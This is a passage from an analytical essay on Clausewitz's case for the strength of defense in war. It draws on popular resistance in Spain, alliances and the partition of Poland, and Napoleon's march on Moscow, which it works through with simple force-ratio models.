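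A position can be worth holding even if it eventually falls. In 1756 a fortified camp at Pirna in Saxony kept Frederick from attacking Bohemia, which the Austrians were not ready to defend. The 17,000 men in the camp had to surrender, but Clausewitz thought Austria would otherwise have lost Bohemia and perhaps even more men. He found camps like this more useful to small countries with little room to retreat, and less risky when the defender could count on relief, bad weather or a popular uprising.

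### How attack and defense overtook each other

Generals of Clausewitz's time often looked down on defense. He blames this on their habit of judging it by whichever defensive method had just stopped working, and he supports his claim with a short history of European tactics.

In the Thirty Years' War and the War of the Spanish Succession, armies took so long to form up for battle that the defender gained a lot by already being in formation. Then troops learned to maneuver, and attack became superior. Defenders recovered by sheltering behind rivers and valleys or on high ground, but attack regained the advantage when armies became mobile enough to cross broken country in separate columns and go around these positions. Defenders stretched their lines to avoid being bypassed, until the lines were so thin that attackers could mass their troops and break through, giving attack the upper hand for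 the third time. In the wars of Clausewitz's time, defenders responded by keeping most of their troops together and out of sight, ready to move once the enemy had shown his plan.

Clausewitz thought attackers were unlikely to find another powerful new means of attack, because warfare had become so simple and natural. Railways, tanks and aircraft proved him wrong. The mistake does limited damage to his argument, because he added that defenders would change their methods again if attackers did find one, and that the ground would always help them.

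The history alone doesn't show that defense is stronger. Attack and defense took turns having the advantage, and someone judging right after any of the three breakthroughs could have concluded that attack was stronger. If Clausewitz attributes every successful attack to an outdated method of defense, it is also hard to say what evidence would count against him. He needs the defender's advantage of ground to explain why defense should keep recovering. He was most confident about this advantage, but later technology has made it less secure. Aircraft can see behind a ridge, and missiles don't have to cross the country in between. However, an attacker who wants to take land still has to send troops over it, and they have to leave their own cover to advance.

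Even if defenders always recover eventually, they may not recover in time. Clausewitz covers almost two centuries of history but doesn't say how long each recovery took. A state that loses a war in six weeks to a new method of attack gains nothing if other armies learn to counter it two years later.

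## Popular resistance and allies

Clausewitz's third reason for the strength of defense is that a defender can usually expect more help from outside its army than an attacker can. Even after a state loses its first battle, its people may resist the invader, and foreign governments that fear the invader may send troops or money. In Chapter 6 of Book VI, Clausewitz lists the inhabitants, the militia and allies among the defender's main resources, along with fortresses.

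### What the inhabitants contribute

Clausewitz starts with the help that unarmed civilians give a defending army. One inhabitant matters as little to a campaign as a drop of water to a river, he writes, but together they matter a good deal. A defending army gets food, carts and lodging from people who are used to obeying their government and know that the law will punish them if they refuse. An invader gets these things only where he sends soldiers to take them, and those soldiers can't fight elsewhere in the meantime.

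The inhabitants also supply information. Clausewitz cares less about great secrets from spies than about the small facts an army needs every day, such as whether a ford is passable or whether cavalry rode through a village that morning. Either side's patrols can ask at the nearest farm, but the invader's have less reason to believe the answer.

Most of the help a population gives a defender requires only obedience, so the defender can get it without inspiring anyone. Clausewitz makes an exception for a population that opposes the war. An invader who keeps local officials in their posts may also gain some of that obedience.

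Clausewitz's model of a militia is the Prussian *Landwehr*, a force of citizens who trained part-time and served in wartime. He thinks it is especially valuable because it has no fixed size and can grow quickly when people feel strongly about a war. Training gives it more of a standing army's strengths but takes away some of this elasticity. He concedes that a militia isn't purely defensive, since the Landwehr also fought abroad between 1813 and 1815, but he claims that a half-trained one is more useful at home.

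After the wars, Prussian conservatives distrusted the Landwehr, and Clausewitz defended it in two essays of 1819. In *‘The most beautiful of wars’*, Scheipers (2016) reads these essays as an argument that military service could give the people a share in the state without a parliament. To draw on this source of strength, a government had to be willing to arm its subjects.

Clausewitz puts a general uprising, as in Spain after 1808, at the top of the scale of popular support for the defender. He considers it a new power in war, not just more cooperation, and gives it its own chapter.

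### The people in arms

Clausewitz calls the people's war a phenomenon of the nineteenth century, and he admits that his chapter on it (Book VI, Chapter 26) contains impressions more than analysis because the subject is so new. Some critics of people's war thought an armed population was as dangerous to order at home as a foreign enemy, an objection Clausewitz sets aside as political. Others thought the effort would do more good in the regular army. He answers that most of it could never go there, because people find the will to fight only when they fight in this way. For example, a farmer willing to ambush a convoy near his village might still hide from the recruiting officer.

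Clausewitz compares popular resistance to evaporation because it acts on an invading army slowly and over its whole surface. The invader has to spread out his troops to escort convoys and guard bridges and passes, and the more widely he spreads them, the more of them the insurgents can reach.

Suppose an invader's supply road is 300 kilometers long and he posts 50 men every 5 kilometers. The 60 posts take 3,000 men. A band of 500 insurgents can attack any post with ten times as many men as it holds and leave before help comes. If the invader makes every post as strong as the band, he needs 30,000 men. The band has then tied down 27,000 extra soldiers and will never fight most of them.

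This works only while the invader doesn't know where the band is. If he finds it, he can send 2,000 men to destroy it and then reduce the posts to their old size. Clausewitz therefore wants insurgents to stay dispersed, like a mist that never condenses into a solid body. If they form one, the enemy will crush it and take many prisoners, and everyone else will decide the war is over and go home.

Clausewitz also wants the insurgents to avoid the invader's main army. They should rise first in provinces at the side of the theater of war, where there are few enemy troops. He observes that people find courage easily where they face no enemy, and their example spreads from district to district until the uprising reaches the invader's supply line. The invader at first sends out small detachments because he dislikes scattering his army. The insurgents overwhelm some of them, and each success brings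 in more fighters.

For similar reasons, insurgents should almost never defend a position. Clausewitz expects them to attack fiercely and tire quickly, but holding a position takes patience and discipline. They lose little by running away, because they planned to do that anyway, but having many people killed or captured would soon discourage them. They can hold a mountain pass or a river crossing for a while. Once the enemy breaks through, they should scatter and go back to surprise attacks.

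Clausewitz gives five conditions for a people's war to succeed:

- The war takes place in the interior of the country.
- A single disaster can't decide it.
- The theater of war is large.
- The national character suits this kind of fighting.
- Mountains, forests, marshes or the style of farming make the country hard to cross.

Clausewitz thinks wealth and population density matter much less to popular resistance than other conditions, although poor people used to hard work tend to fight better. Scattered farmhouses help, because an invader can punish a rebellious village by quartering troops in it or burning it down, but can't easily do the same to hundreds of separate farms.

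Even under these conditions, Clausewitz doesn't expect insurgents to win alone. He says that would require a country larger than any in Europe except Russia, or an invading army impossibly small for the area it occupied. Insurgents need a regular army fighting in the same war. An invader has to concentrate his troops to fight an army and disperse them to fight insurgents, so he can't deal properly with both.

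Small detachments of regular soldiers should also join the insurgents. They give the inhabitants confidence, and with their help some bands can grow large enough to attack the invader's garrisons. But sending too many weakens the main army, attracts enemy troops, uses up the district's food and tempts the inhabitants to leave the fighting to the soldiers.

A government can call on the people to resist before the decisive battle, while its army retreats into the interior, or after losing that battle. Clausewitz insists that even after such a defeat, no state should assume that its existence depends on one battle, because the invader will weaken as he advances and help may come from abroad. Continued resistance may at least bring better peace terms.

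### His bolder plan of 1812

Clausewitz had expected more from popular resistance when Napoleon dominated Prussia. In 1810 and 1811 he lectured at the war academy in Berlin on "small war", by which he meant the use of small units in the field. His examples, quoted in E-International Relations' *Review* of the English edition, are fights involving 20 to 400 soldiers that aren't part of a larger battle. Eighteenth-century officers had written manuals on such fighting, which they considered secondary to the main campaign.

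Clausewitz went further in a memorandum of February 1812, written to justify leaving Prussian service. He proposed a rising modeled on Spain, the Tyrol and the Vendée, a region of western France that had rebelled against the revolutionary government in 1793. The militia and the *Landsturm*, a general levy of the population, would avoid major battles, cut the French off from their supplies and stop them from taking food. He thought this could be more decisive than the "dubious fortune of battles". He expected the French to respond with atrocities and urged the Prussians to commit worse ones until the French returned to restraint. This was a poor reading of the war in Spain, where reprisals mostly led to more reprisals.

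Daase and Schindler (2009), in *Clausewitz, Guerillakrieg und Terrorismus*, consider Clausewitz one of the first theorists of wars of national liberation. They are particularly interested in a passage of the memorandum where he adds a third level, political defense, to tactical and strategic defense. In political defense, a nation fights for its freedom or existence. Insurgents defend their country but usually start the fights, so they are politically and strategically on the defensive but tactically on the offensive.

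This distinction clears up an apparent contradiction in Book VI, where Clausewitz treats people's war as a strength of defense but says insurgents shouldn't defend positions. Insurgents have an advantage because they live in the country and only have to keep themselves in the field, while the invader has to control everything. This doesn't support the claim that the side that waits has the advantage in a battle.

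Scholars disagree about how early Clausewitz had these ideas. Daase and Schindler find the beginnings of the ideas in the lectures, while the historian Beatrice Heuser thinks the lectures are no more interesting than earlier manuals. Heuser is probably right about the lectures, which are mainly about tactics, but her criticism doesn't apply to the memorandum.

Prussia never tried the plan. In 1813 the king issued an edict calling for a Landsturm, but according to Scheipers nobody put it into effect, and a revision in July all but suspended it. *On War* is more cautious than the memorandum and treats popular resistance as a support for the regular army. The Spanish war gave Clausewitz good reason for this change.

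### Spain after 1808

In 1808 Napoleon forced the Spanish king to abdicate and gave the throne to his own brother Joseph. On 2 May a crowd in Madrid clashed with French troops, who numbered 30,000 in the city. The fighting and the executions the next day killed 413 inhabitants. In his review of Ronald Fraser's *Napoleon's Cursed War* for Reviews in History, the historian Mark Lawrence describes the event as closer to a mass panic than a planned rising. Risings followed in the provinces, but none in places that French troops controlled, much as Clausewitz would have predicted.

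Spain's regular army won the country's greatest early success in July 1808, when about 30,000 troops trapped a French corps at Bailén and took some 17,000 prisoners. Napoleon then came to Spain himself, and over the next year the French beat one Spanish army after another in the open field. Bands of irregulars, called guerrillas after the Spanish for "little war", kept fighting behind French lines.

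The French had about 325,000 men in the Peninsula in January 1810, according to Surf Wiki, an open encyclopedia and a weak source for such figures. Masséna took only a fifth of that number into Portugal later that year. The historian John Tone, quoted in The History Avenue's *The Peninsular War (1808-1814) vs. Spanish War of Independence* (2023), attributes the difference to the guerrillas, who he says forced Napoleon to use hundreds of thousands of troops for occupation duties. That probably gives the guerrillas too much credit, because some of the other 260,000 men were besieging fortresses, watching the remaining Spanish armies or lying sick in hospital.

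The guerrillas also contributed to the sickness. Fraser argues that they fought a "battle for food" which cut French rations, and that French troops fell ill more often in Spain than anywhere else in Napoleon's Europe. He notes that Wellington stayed out of the Spanish interior from December 1809 to May 1812. For most of that time Spain had no effective army there either, so the guerrillas were the only armed force opposing the occupation. Fraser thinks the population might have accepted French rule without the guerrillas.

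Charles Esdaile, a leading British historian of the war, disagrees. Theatrum Belli's *la guerilla espagnole dans la guerre contre les armees napoleoniennes* quotes his judgment that the guerrillas probably did the allied cause more harm than good between the end of 1808 and the beginning of 1812. He argues that by weakening the regular army, they brought closer the day when the French could turn on them, and then on Wellington, with overwhelming force. Clausewitz tried to answer this old objection, which depends on whether the men in the bands would otherwise have served as soldiers.

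Many of the Spanish guerrillas probably wouldn't have joined the regular army. *The Fatal Knot* (Tone, 2005) describes those of Navarre, in the north, as landowning peasants who fought to protect their established position. Small farmers were also the largest single group in Fraser's database of 751 guerrillas, and most of the 16 large bands that existed by 1811 operated in the north, where such farmers were common. These men had land and crops to protect, and little reason to join an army hundreds of kilometers away. The evidence is thin, however. Farmers make up only 11.3% of Fraser's weighted total, against 8.2% for clergy, and Hennessy notes in *Spain's Invisible Army* that perhaps 80% of Spaniards couldn't read or write, so few left any record of their motives.

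Esdaile's objection applies better to the other men in the bands. Some had deserted from the army, and the bands had conscripted others whom the army might have taken. Lawrence adds that both guerrillas and French raiders plundered villagers in Catalonia. Fraser accepts that guerrillas terrorized village officials, some of whom were profiting from land the new regime had confiscated. So part of the population that Clausewitz imagines as loyal was frightened. The French went hungry whether villagers were loyal or afraid, but bands that live by force can't expect the willing help and information he counted on.

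The most successful bands also stopped operating as small, scattered groups. Francisco Espoz y Mina, a farmer from Navarre, built up a force the size of a division and paid for it partly by taxing French goods at the border. In the autumn of 1810 the French sent a division to hunt him down, but it failed. Clausewitz allows larger bodies at the edges of a theater, but Mina's grew up next to the main road from France. He could risk this because the French were never free to concentrate all their forces against him.

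Historians commonly attribute the French defeat to this combination. Esdaile, in *The Spanish Guerrillas in the Peninsular War*, summarizes their view that the guerrillas kept the French too dispersed to crush Wellington, who in turn kept them too busy to crush the guerrillas. Esdaile (2019), in *The Peninsular War guerrilla and its antecedents*, finds that irregular resistance and the destruction of crops had already defeated a Spanish invasion of Portugal in 1762. Mina himself knew that the guerrillas couldn't expel the French alone. Napoleon also weakened the French position by withdrawing troops from Spain for his invasion of Russia shortly before Wellington advanced.

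### When popular resistance fails

In 1809 the peasants of the Tyrol rose against Napoleon's Bavarian allies and beat them several times. The mountains were ideal for a revolt, but its success depended on Austria being at war with France. Austria made peace in October, French and Bavarian troops moved in, and the revolt collapsed within weeks. The French shot its leader, Andreas Hofer, the following February.

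An invaded population does not always resist. In April 1823 a French army of nearly 100,000 men entered Spain to restore the absolute power of King Ferdinand VII, whom a liberal government had forced to accept a constitution. The army had to cross the same mountains as Napoleon's armies, and many of the same peasants still lived there. But it paid for its food and came to help the king and the Church, and much of the rural population welcomed it. By October the king was free and the war was over. Spain's strength in 1808 had come from what its people thought of the invader, and generals could not have created it by giving orders.

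Popular enthusiasm does not always save a defense. Clausewitz compares two invasions of Holland, whose defenders could flood the land in front of their main line. In 1672 this line stopped the French, who had brought 150,000 men to the war. In 1787 a Prussian army of only 25,000 got through, although republican feeling in Holland was strong. Clausewitz blames the Dutch for entrusting their defense to a commission, whereas in 1672 one man, the Prince of Orange, had led them.

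Severe repression has also defeated popular resistance. In the South African War of 1899 to 1902, Boer farmers fought on as mounted guerrillas after the British had captured their capitals. They had the scattered farms that Clausewitz recommended, but the British burned about 30,000 of them and put the families in camps, where some 28,000 Boers died, most of them children. Many thousands of Black Africans died in separate camps. The British also divided the country with lines of small forts, and in May 1902 the last 20,000 or so fighters surrendered. Clausewitz was wrong to think that an invader couldn't easily punish people who lived far apart, though Britain needed an enormous army to do it.

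In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), Ivan Arreguín-Toft examined nearly 200 conflicts since 1800 in which one side had at least five times the other's material power, measured by population and armed forces. The weaker side won about 29% of them. Its share of victories rose from 12% in the first half of the nineteenth century to more than half after 1950.

Arreguín-Toft explains this by the match between the two sides' strategies. He calls a strategy direct if it targets the enemy's armed forces and indirect if it targets their will to fight, and counts both guerrilla warfare and the deliberate brutalizing of civilians as indirect. The strong side won 76% of the time when both sides used the same type of strategy, but the weak side won 63% of the time when the types differed. Guerrillas therefore did well against conventional attacks, but much less well against an enemy prepared to brutalize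 civilians, as the British did in South Africa.

Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson, in *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), studied 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 and found a similar trend. Governments and occupiers won about four-fifths of them before the First World War and about two-fifths afterward. Lyall and Wilson attribute the decline to mechanization. They argue that soldiers who lived off the countryside had to deal with its inhabitants and learned who was who, while soldiers who arrive in vehicles with their own supplies learn much less. If they are right, an invader who no longer depends on local supplies can lose a source of information about the population.

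In a third study, *How Insurgencies End* (2010), Ben Connable and Martin Libicki found less lopsided results. Of the 73 finished modern insurgencies they counted, governments won 28, insurgents won 26, and 19 had mixed results.

None of these rates measures the strength of defense directly. Many of the wars were rebellions against a country's own government, not resistance to an invasion. The samples also leave out risings that an army crushed before they became large enough to count, which makes insurgents look more successful than they were. The change since 1945 may have other causes, because colonial powers were often fighting for places whose loss did not threaten them, and many insurgents received foreign weapons or had a safe refuge across a border. Still, if resources decided everything, a side with a fifth of its enemy's resources would hardly win three wars in ten.

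### Why other states might help the defender

Clausewitz recognizes that attackers have allies too, but he argues that the defender can have a special kind of ally, a state whose own interests depend on his survival. In 1810, for example, Britain helped Portugal partly because French control of Portugal would have hurt Britain.

Clausewitz bases this on a theory of the balance of power. The interests of European states overlap in so many ways that any large change will hurt several of them. Most states therefore do better if things stay as they are. An attacker wants to change something and a defender usually doesn't, so most states' interests align with the defender's. Clausewitz expects this balance to arise without anyone organizing it, wherever civilized states have many dealings with each other. He cites as proof Europe's survival as a collection of separate states for more than a thousand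 years.

Clausewitz grants that the interest in stability is only a tendency, which a strong enough aggressor can overcome. He also grants that a state that has the whole system against it can't expect help merely because it is attacked. In 1814 France was the defender, but no one came to its rescue. Foreign help went to the advancing states, which wanted to restore the old order.

Clausewitz's historical proof is weaker than it looks, because a system of states can survive while many of its members disappear. In 1803, a reorganization of Germany abolished more than a hundred small states and gave most of their land to larger ones, partly as compensation for territory lost to France. Europe was still divided into separate states afterward.

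### The partition of Poland

Clausewitz addresses the partition of Poland, the hardest case for his argument. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the country, which he says had eight million people, in 1772, 1793 and 1795, until nothing was left of it. No other state fought to save it. Critics of the balance of power constantly cited the partition, and Clausewitz admits that it looks like proof against him.

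Clausewitz replies that Poland had stopped being a proper European state. He calls it a "Tartar state", says it had played no independent part in politics for a century, and compares it to a public road on which foreign armies jostled each other. The Russians already did as they liked there. He argues that if Poland had been able to defend itself, the three powers would have hesitated, and France, Sweden and Turkey could have helped, but that nobody can preserve a state that depends entirely on others.

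Prejudice accounts for some of this. Scheipers confirms that Clausewitz disliked the Poles, although she thinks "Tartar" referred more to their irregular way of fighting than to their race. He also had political motives. In 1831, during a Polish revolt against Russia, he wrote two essays opposing the restoration of Poland because he feared it would become an ally of France. He was also a general in the army of Prussia, one of the states that had partitioned Poland.

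Clausewitz also gets important facts wrong. He claims that the leading Poles didn't want reform and that reform would have taken half a century or more. But the Polish parliament adopted a new constitution in May 1791 that strengthened the government and provided for a larger army. Russia invaded the next year, largely to undo it. Prussia had signed a defensive alliance with Poland in 1790, but it refused to help and then took part of the country in 1793.

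Poland also shows how a balance of power can harm a weak state. None of the three partitioning powers wanted the others to grow at its expense. By taking land together, they could all expand without upsetting the balance among themselves, and so preserve the stability that Clausewitz says was in their interest.

Clausewitz's reply rescues part of his argument but narrows it considerably. If a victim gets no help, he can always say that it wasn't sound enough to deserve any, and then no case could count against him. He avoids this only if he can identify a sound state before anyone attacks it. He suggests checking whether the state has a working government and an army able to resist. With that condition, the claim becomes that allies add to a defense that already exists, and the states that most need rescue are the least likely to get it. This is plausible and fits Portugal in 1810, but it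 makes foreign help depend on the defender's own politics.

### The coalition of 1813 and the free-rider problem

Napoleon's defeat supports Clausewitz's view of allies. Prussia joined Russia against him early in 1813, and Austria followed in August. Britain subsidized all three. Bavaria changed sides in October, and that month the allies brought more than 300,000 men to Leipzig against Napoleon's army of about 200,000.

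The years before 1813 fit Clausewitz's view of allies less well. Austria and Russia fought Napoleon in 1805 while Prussia stood aside. Prussia fought in 1806 without Austria, and Austria fought in 1809 without Prussia or Russia. In 1812 Austria and Prussia sent troops to help Napoleon invade Russia. Prussia did not have Britain, Russia and Austria all fighting on its side until August 1813, nearly seven years after Jena.

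Fear and defeat explain much of this delay, as does the free-rider problem. If a coalition defeats a conqueror, every state he threatened is safer, including those that did nothing. Each state therefore has a reason to let the others fight.

Suppose four states each value the conqueror's defeat at 100, and each loses 30 if it fights. Every state that joins the fight raises the chance of defeating him by 15 percentage points. If all four join, the chance rises by 60 points, so each gains 60, loses 30 and is 30 better off. But a state that stays out while the other three fight gains 45 and loses nothing. Joining would add only 15 to its gain, less than the 30 it would lose by fighting. Each state reasons the same way, so none of them fights, although all four would be better off if they all did.

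In general, with *n* states, a value *V*, a cost *c* and an increase *q* in the chance of success for each state that joins, the problem arises when

*qV* < *c* < *nqV*

A state will join for its own sake only if *qV* is greater than *c*. Austria's decision fits this condition. In 1812 its army would probably have made little difference against Napoleon at full strength. After he lost most of his army in Russia, Austria could change the outcome, which made *q* much larger. British subsidies also reduced *c*. The allies therefore gathered only after Russia had done great damage to the invader, and a weaker victim might not have lasted long enough to benefit from their help.

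In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser explain why the largest member of an alliance tends to pay more than its share of the cost. It has the most to lose, so it will pay for substantial defense whatever the others do, which lets them spend less. A coalition may therefore form more easily around one very large member than among many small states.

Popular resistance has a free-rider problem too. A villager benefits if the French leave, whether or not he risked his life to drive them out. Spanish farmers who protected their own crops had a private reason to fight, and some bands forced men to join. Clausewitz relies on patriotic feeling to overcome the problem among the people but says little about how governments overcome it.

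### How often states combine against a conqueror

Later research supports Clausewitz best for the region and period he knew. Jack Levy and William Thompson examined five centuries of great-power alliances in *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010). European states frequently formed coalitions against a land power that threatened to dominate the continent, but did so much less often against the leading sea power, even when it was very strong. Levy and Thompson explain that sea powers mostly wanted markets, while a dominant army next door threatened a state's territory. States therefore respond more to the threat of conquest than to power itself.

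The historian Paul Schroeder is more skeptical, even about Europe. In *Historical Reality vs. Neo-realist Theory* (1994), he argues that threatened states often tried to avoid the danger by declaring themselves neutral, or joined the stronger side hoping for protection or a share of the gains. Bavaria sided with the stronger power for years before 1813. The two findings are compatible, because a count of coalitions includes the states that eventually fought but can miss how many others stayed neutral or changed sides first.

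States outside modern Europe have been less successful at combining against a rising power. In *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), William Wohlforth and colleagues studied eight other systems of states, including the ancient Middle East, the Mediterranean in the time of Rome, and China before its unification. They found that attempts to combine often failed and that one state frequently came to dominate the rest. The attempts failed partly because of free riding and partly because states couldn't tell early enough which neighbor was the real danger.

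The clearest of these cases is China in the third century BC, where the kingdom of Qin had six main rivals. Together they were stronger than Qin, and they formed alliances against it several times. Qin broke up the alliances with bribes and separate deals, then conquered its rivals one at a time. The last, which had not helped the other five, surrendered in 221 BC.

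## How an attack weakens as it advances

An invader can win every battle and still end up too weak to keep what he has taken. This is the last of Clausewitz's four reasons for the strength of defense. It requires the least effort from the defender, because the advance itself weakens the invader as long as the defender's army survives.

### Seven causes of decline

Clausewitz lists seven causes of this decline, with little explanation, in the fourth chapter of Book VII (*On War, vol. 3*). He explains most of them in a longer chapter at the end of that book.

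1. The attacker has to occupy what he conquers. He controls only the places where he keeps troops, so every province and large town costs him a garrison.
2. He has to protect his supply line. It grows longer with each march, and in hostile country small parties can raid it from either side.
3. He loses men in battle and to sickness. A soldier who falls ill on the march can seldom catch up with an army that keeps advancing.
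4. His stores and reinforcements are farther away. Clausewitz compares a conquering army to a lamp that dims as the oil sinks away from the flame. Conquered provinces can supply food, but most recruits have to come from home.
5. Fortresses occupy his troops. To blockade one near his supply line he needs at least twice as many men as the garrison has, and half of that garrison may be people who had taken no part in the war until then.
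6. His own side relaxes. People feel safe after a victory, just when following it up takes more effort.
7. His allies may leave him. States that helped him bring down an enemy may not want to see that enemy destroyed.

Garrisons, road guards and blockades take healthy men away from the front, so an attacker can weaken there without losing anyone.

Marching wears out any army, including a defender's. Clausewitz gives the example of General York's Prussian corps, which marched back and forth across Silesia and Saxony in 1813 without going far from home. It had about 40,000 men in mid-August and 12,000 at Leipzig two months later. It had lost 12,000 men in battle and 16,000 to sickness and exhaustion. An invader differs mainly in that he has more trouble replacing the men he loses.

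### What can make an attacker stronger

Clausewitz also lists seven gains from an advance. A beaten army usually loses more men than the victor, along with storehouses and bridges. The invader takes over provinces that supplied the enemy with money and recruits, and feeds his own troops there. If he gets far enough, he may cut regions off from their government. The enemy's allies may change sides, and the enemy may lose heart.

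An invasion tends to weaken the invader before it weakens the defender. Losing provinces hardly affects a defender until the invader has overrun a quarter or a third of the country, but blockading a fortress weakens the invader's army from the first day. Clausewitz therefore thinks that the defender can weaken faster than the attacker but seldom does.

The effect on morale is the hardest to predict, because a defeat can stun a nation or enrage it. A general must guess whether the enemy's army will hold together after the first blow or shatter like a Bologna phial, a glass vessel that breaks when scratched. Clausewitz expects a large state's small allies to desert it after a defeat, so the victor grows stronger with each blow. When the defeated state is small, other states are more likely to intervene on its behalf.

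### Why every attack ends in a defense

An attacking army has to stop to sleep, collect food and wait for reinforcements, and during each halt it is on the defensive. It also has to defend the land behind it at all times. Clausewitz calls this unavoidable defense the attack's "original sin, its seed of mortality".

An attacker is poorly placed to defend himself when he halts. In the evening the defender rests in a position he chose and prepared, while the attacker has groped his way into an unfamiliar camp. During a longer halt, the defender has his fortresses and stores nearby, while the attacker's situation is "like that of a bird on a tree". The attacker only loses time by halting, whereas the defender gains from his counterattacks.

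Unless an attack leads directly to peace, the attacker must eventually stop and hold what he has. Clausewitz therefore thinks a general deciding whether to attack should consider the defense he will end up with. If he has destroyed the enemy's army by then, even a bad defense will do.

### The culminating point

A few attacks have led straight to peace. Clausewitz says most lead only to the culminating point, where the attacker can do no more than hold his gains and wait for the enemy to negotiate. If he advances past that point, the enemy strikes back, usually with more force than the original attack.

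Clausewitz gives two main reasons for this violence. The invader has not had time to organize the country he has taken, so he has little to fall back on. His soldiers also expected another victory, so a serious defeat shocks them all the more, just as the enemy becomes bold.

The reaction is worse the farther the attacker has advanced. Early in the campaign of 1812, the Russians considered sending an army against Napoleon's rear while their main force held a camp at Drissa. The French outnumbered them three to one and had about 220 kilometers to retreat to the river Niemen, where they had entered Russia. Clausewitz says the move would have been "the wildest folly". When the Russians threatened the French rear at Moscow, they had the larger army, and the French had 830 kilometers to retreat.

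In Clausewitz's view, an attacker's superior strength is there to be used, so losing it is not in itself a mistake. The general is right to use even the last of it if that brings peace, but the enemy must give in before it runs out.

The culminating point explains nothing if people place it wherever an attack happened to fail. But Clausewitz offers some signs that an attacker has probably reached it, such as having to halt his advance for a siege or spread his troops out to the sides to protect his rear.

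### The march to Moscow

Napoleon's invasion of Russia is Clausewitz's main example of an attacker who ruined himself. He follows the central part of the French army, which marched on Moscow:

| Place and date in 1812 | Men in the French center | Distance from the Niemen |
|---|---|---|
| River Niemen, 24 June | 301,000 | 0 km |
| Smolensk, 15 August | 182,000 | 520 km |
| Borodino, 7 September | 130,000 | 770 km |
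| Moscow, mid-September | 90,000 | 890 km |

Napoleon had detached about 13,000 men, so he had lost some 197,000. Clausewitz says fewer than a third of them fell in battle. Before Smolensk, he counts at most 10,000 battle casualties, against 95,000 men who fell sick or straggled. The weather was still warm then, and the roads were mostly sand. The army wasn't marching fast. It took 82 days to reach Moscow, including rests of two weeks at Vilna and eleven days at Vitebsk. Clausewitz blames the huge number of men on one road, the shortage of food, and an enemy who retreated without fleeing.

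The claim about battle losses seems to be right, though only narrowly. According to Greenspan, the two sides together had at least 70,000 casualties at Borodino, and historians usually put the French share at around 30,000. The French lost perhaps 18,000 more in the fighting at Smolensk and just beyond it. Adding the earlier 10,000 gives 58,000, or 29% of the total.

New World Encyclopedia's *French invasion of Russia* puts the main group at 285,000 men, slightly below Clausewitz's figure. It also attributes more French losses to hunger, desertion, typhus and suicide than to all the battles, and says most of the losses occurred on the way to Moscow. Estimates of the whole invading army vary more. Clausewitz counts 600,000 men crossing the Niemen. Mark's *Napoleon's Invasion of Russia* gives 615,000, New World Encyclopedia gives 690,000, and the Moscow Times' *footsore forces*, a review of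 Adam Zamoyski's history of the campaign, gives nearly half a million. The estimates probably differ partly because only some include troops who followed later.

This agreement about when the French died is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two accounts partly share a source. Clausewitz took his figures from Georges de Chambray, a French officer who wrote a history of the campaign. New World Encyclopedia relies on a graph of the army's losses by the engineer Charles Joseph Minard, who also took some of his figures from Chambray. Clausewitz's figures sometimes conflict, too. In one place he gives losses that would leave more than 140,000 men after Borodino, but in another he has only 130,000 there before the battle.

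The Russians suffered almost as badly when they went on the attack. By Clausewitz's count, the army that followed Napoleon out of Russia left Kaluga with 120,000 men and reached Vilna with 30,000, although few had died fighting. A winter march of that length could evidently destroy an army even in its own country, among friendly people.

Clausewitz also blames Napoleon for much of the disaster. Napoleon started late in the year, wasted lives in his battles, neglected his supplies and his line of retreat, and stayed too long in Moscow. Clausewitz thinks that without these mistakes Napoleon could have brought home 250,000 of his 600,000 men. Only about 50,000 got back across the Niemen in organized units. By this reckoning, the mistakes account for 200,000 of the men lost and the invasion itself for the other 350,000.

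Yet Clausewitz denies that Napoleon failed by going too far. Russia was too big to occupy with half a million men, so his only hope was to take Moscow and frighten the tsar into making peace. The tsar refused, and Napoleon had nothing else to try. Clausewitz thinks that stopping in Lithuania for the winter would have left him fighting an expensive defensive war in the east as well as the one in Spain.

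### Locating the point with numbers

A simple model shows how an invader's position can change along the way. The French center shrank by about 9% for every 100 kilometers before Smolensk. Suppose another invader starts with 200,000 men and loses 10% of his remaining strength every 100 kilometers, including the men he leaves behind as garrisons. The defender retreats and keeps all of his 100,000 men. After *x* kilometers the force ratio is

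*r* = 2 × 0.9^(*x*/100)

Suppose the invader needs a ratio of 1.5 for an even chance when he attacks, and a ratio of 1 to hold his ground in hostile country. His ratio falls to 1.5 after 273 kilometers, so he should try to force a battle before then. It falls to 1 at

*x* = 100 × ln(2) / ln(1/0.9) ≈ 658 kilometers

The attacker reaches his culminating point at 658 kilometers. Between 273 and 658 kilometers, he can probably hold what he has taken, but he will probably lose a battle he starts. If the defender's army also grows by 3% for every 100 kilometers it falls back, the culminating point comes sooner, at about 514 kilometers.

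Doubling the invading army would add another 658 kilometers to its advance if the rate of loss stayed the same, but Clausewitz gives reasons to think the rate would rise. A bigger army has to gather food from a wider area and takes longer to do everything, and each man spends more of his day marching and waiting.

Napoleon began with somewhat more than twice as many men as the Russians in front of him, and the two sides were about equal at Borodino, after 770 kilometers. This is close to the model's result, but partly by luck, since the French shrank by about 17% for every 100 kilometers after Smolensk, much of it because of Borodino, and the Russians were losing men too. Napoleon also attacked at Borodino with equal numbers and took the battlefield. Clausewitz credits the French with higher morale, but they suffered heavy losses and the Russian army escaped.

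### If defense is stronger, how can an attacker go too far?

Clausewitz noticed that his theory seems to rule out the danger of advancing too far. An invader who is still strong enough to attack should be more than strong enough to defend, so he could advance until he was too weak to attack and then stop safely.

If an attacker needs 1.5 times the defender's strength for an even chance, a defender needs only 1/1.5, or 0.67, of the attacker's. In the model, an invader who could defend himself that well would be safe for the first 1,043 kilometers of his advance. This safety margin ought therefore to be 770 kilometers, measured from the point where he should have stopped attacking.

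Clausewitz argues that an invader who goes on the defensive has lost most of what makes defense strong. He can still use the ground, but he has no prepared theater of war, and the inhabitants now help his enemy. Waiting also does less for him, because an enemy who has lost land is more likely to attack than one who has lost nothing. The cautious Daun left Frederick the Great in peace in Silesia and Saxony, but Clausewitz thinks even he would never have done so in Austrian Bohemia.

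The safety margin therefore shrinks. The model accounted for this with the assumption that the invader needs equal numbers to hold his ground, which reduced the limit of his advance from 1,043 to 658 kilometers. If he needs 1.2 times the enemy's strength, the limit is 485 kilometers.

An invader may also fail to notice that he has passed the culminating point of his attack. Clausewitz compares him to a horse pulling a load uphill, which finds it easier to keep going than to stop. A commander who has set his mind on a goal needs time to take in the reasons against it, and his army keeps marching in the meantime. But Clausewitz says most generals make the opposite mistake and stop too early.

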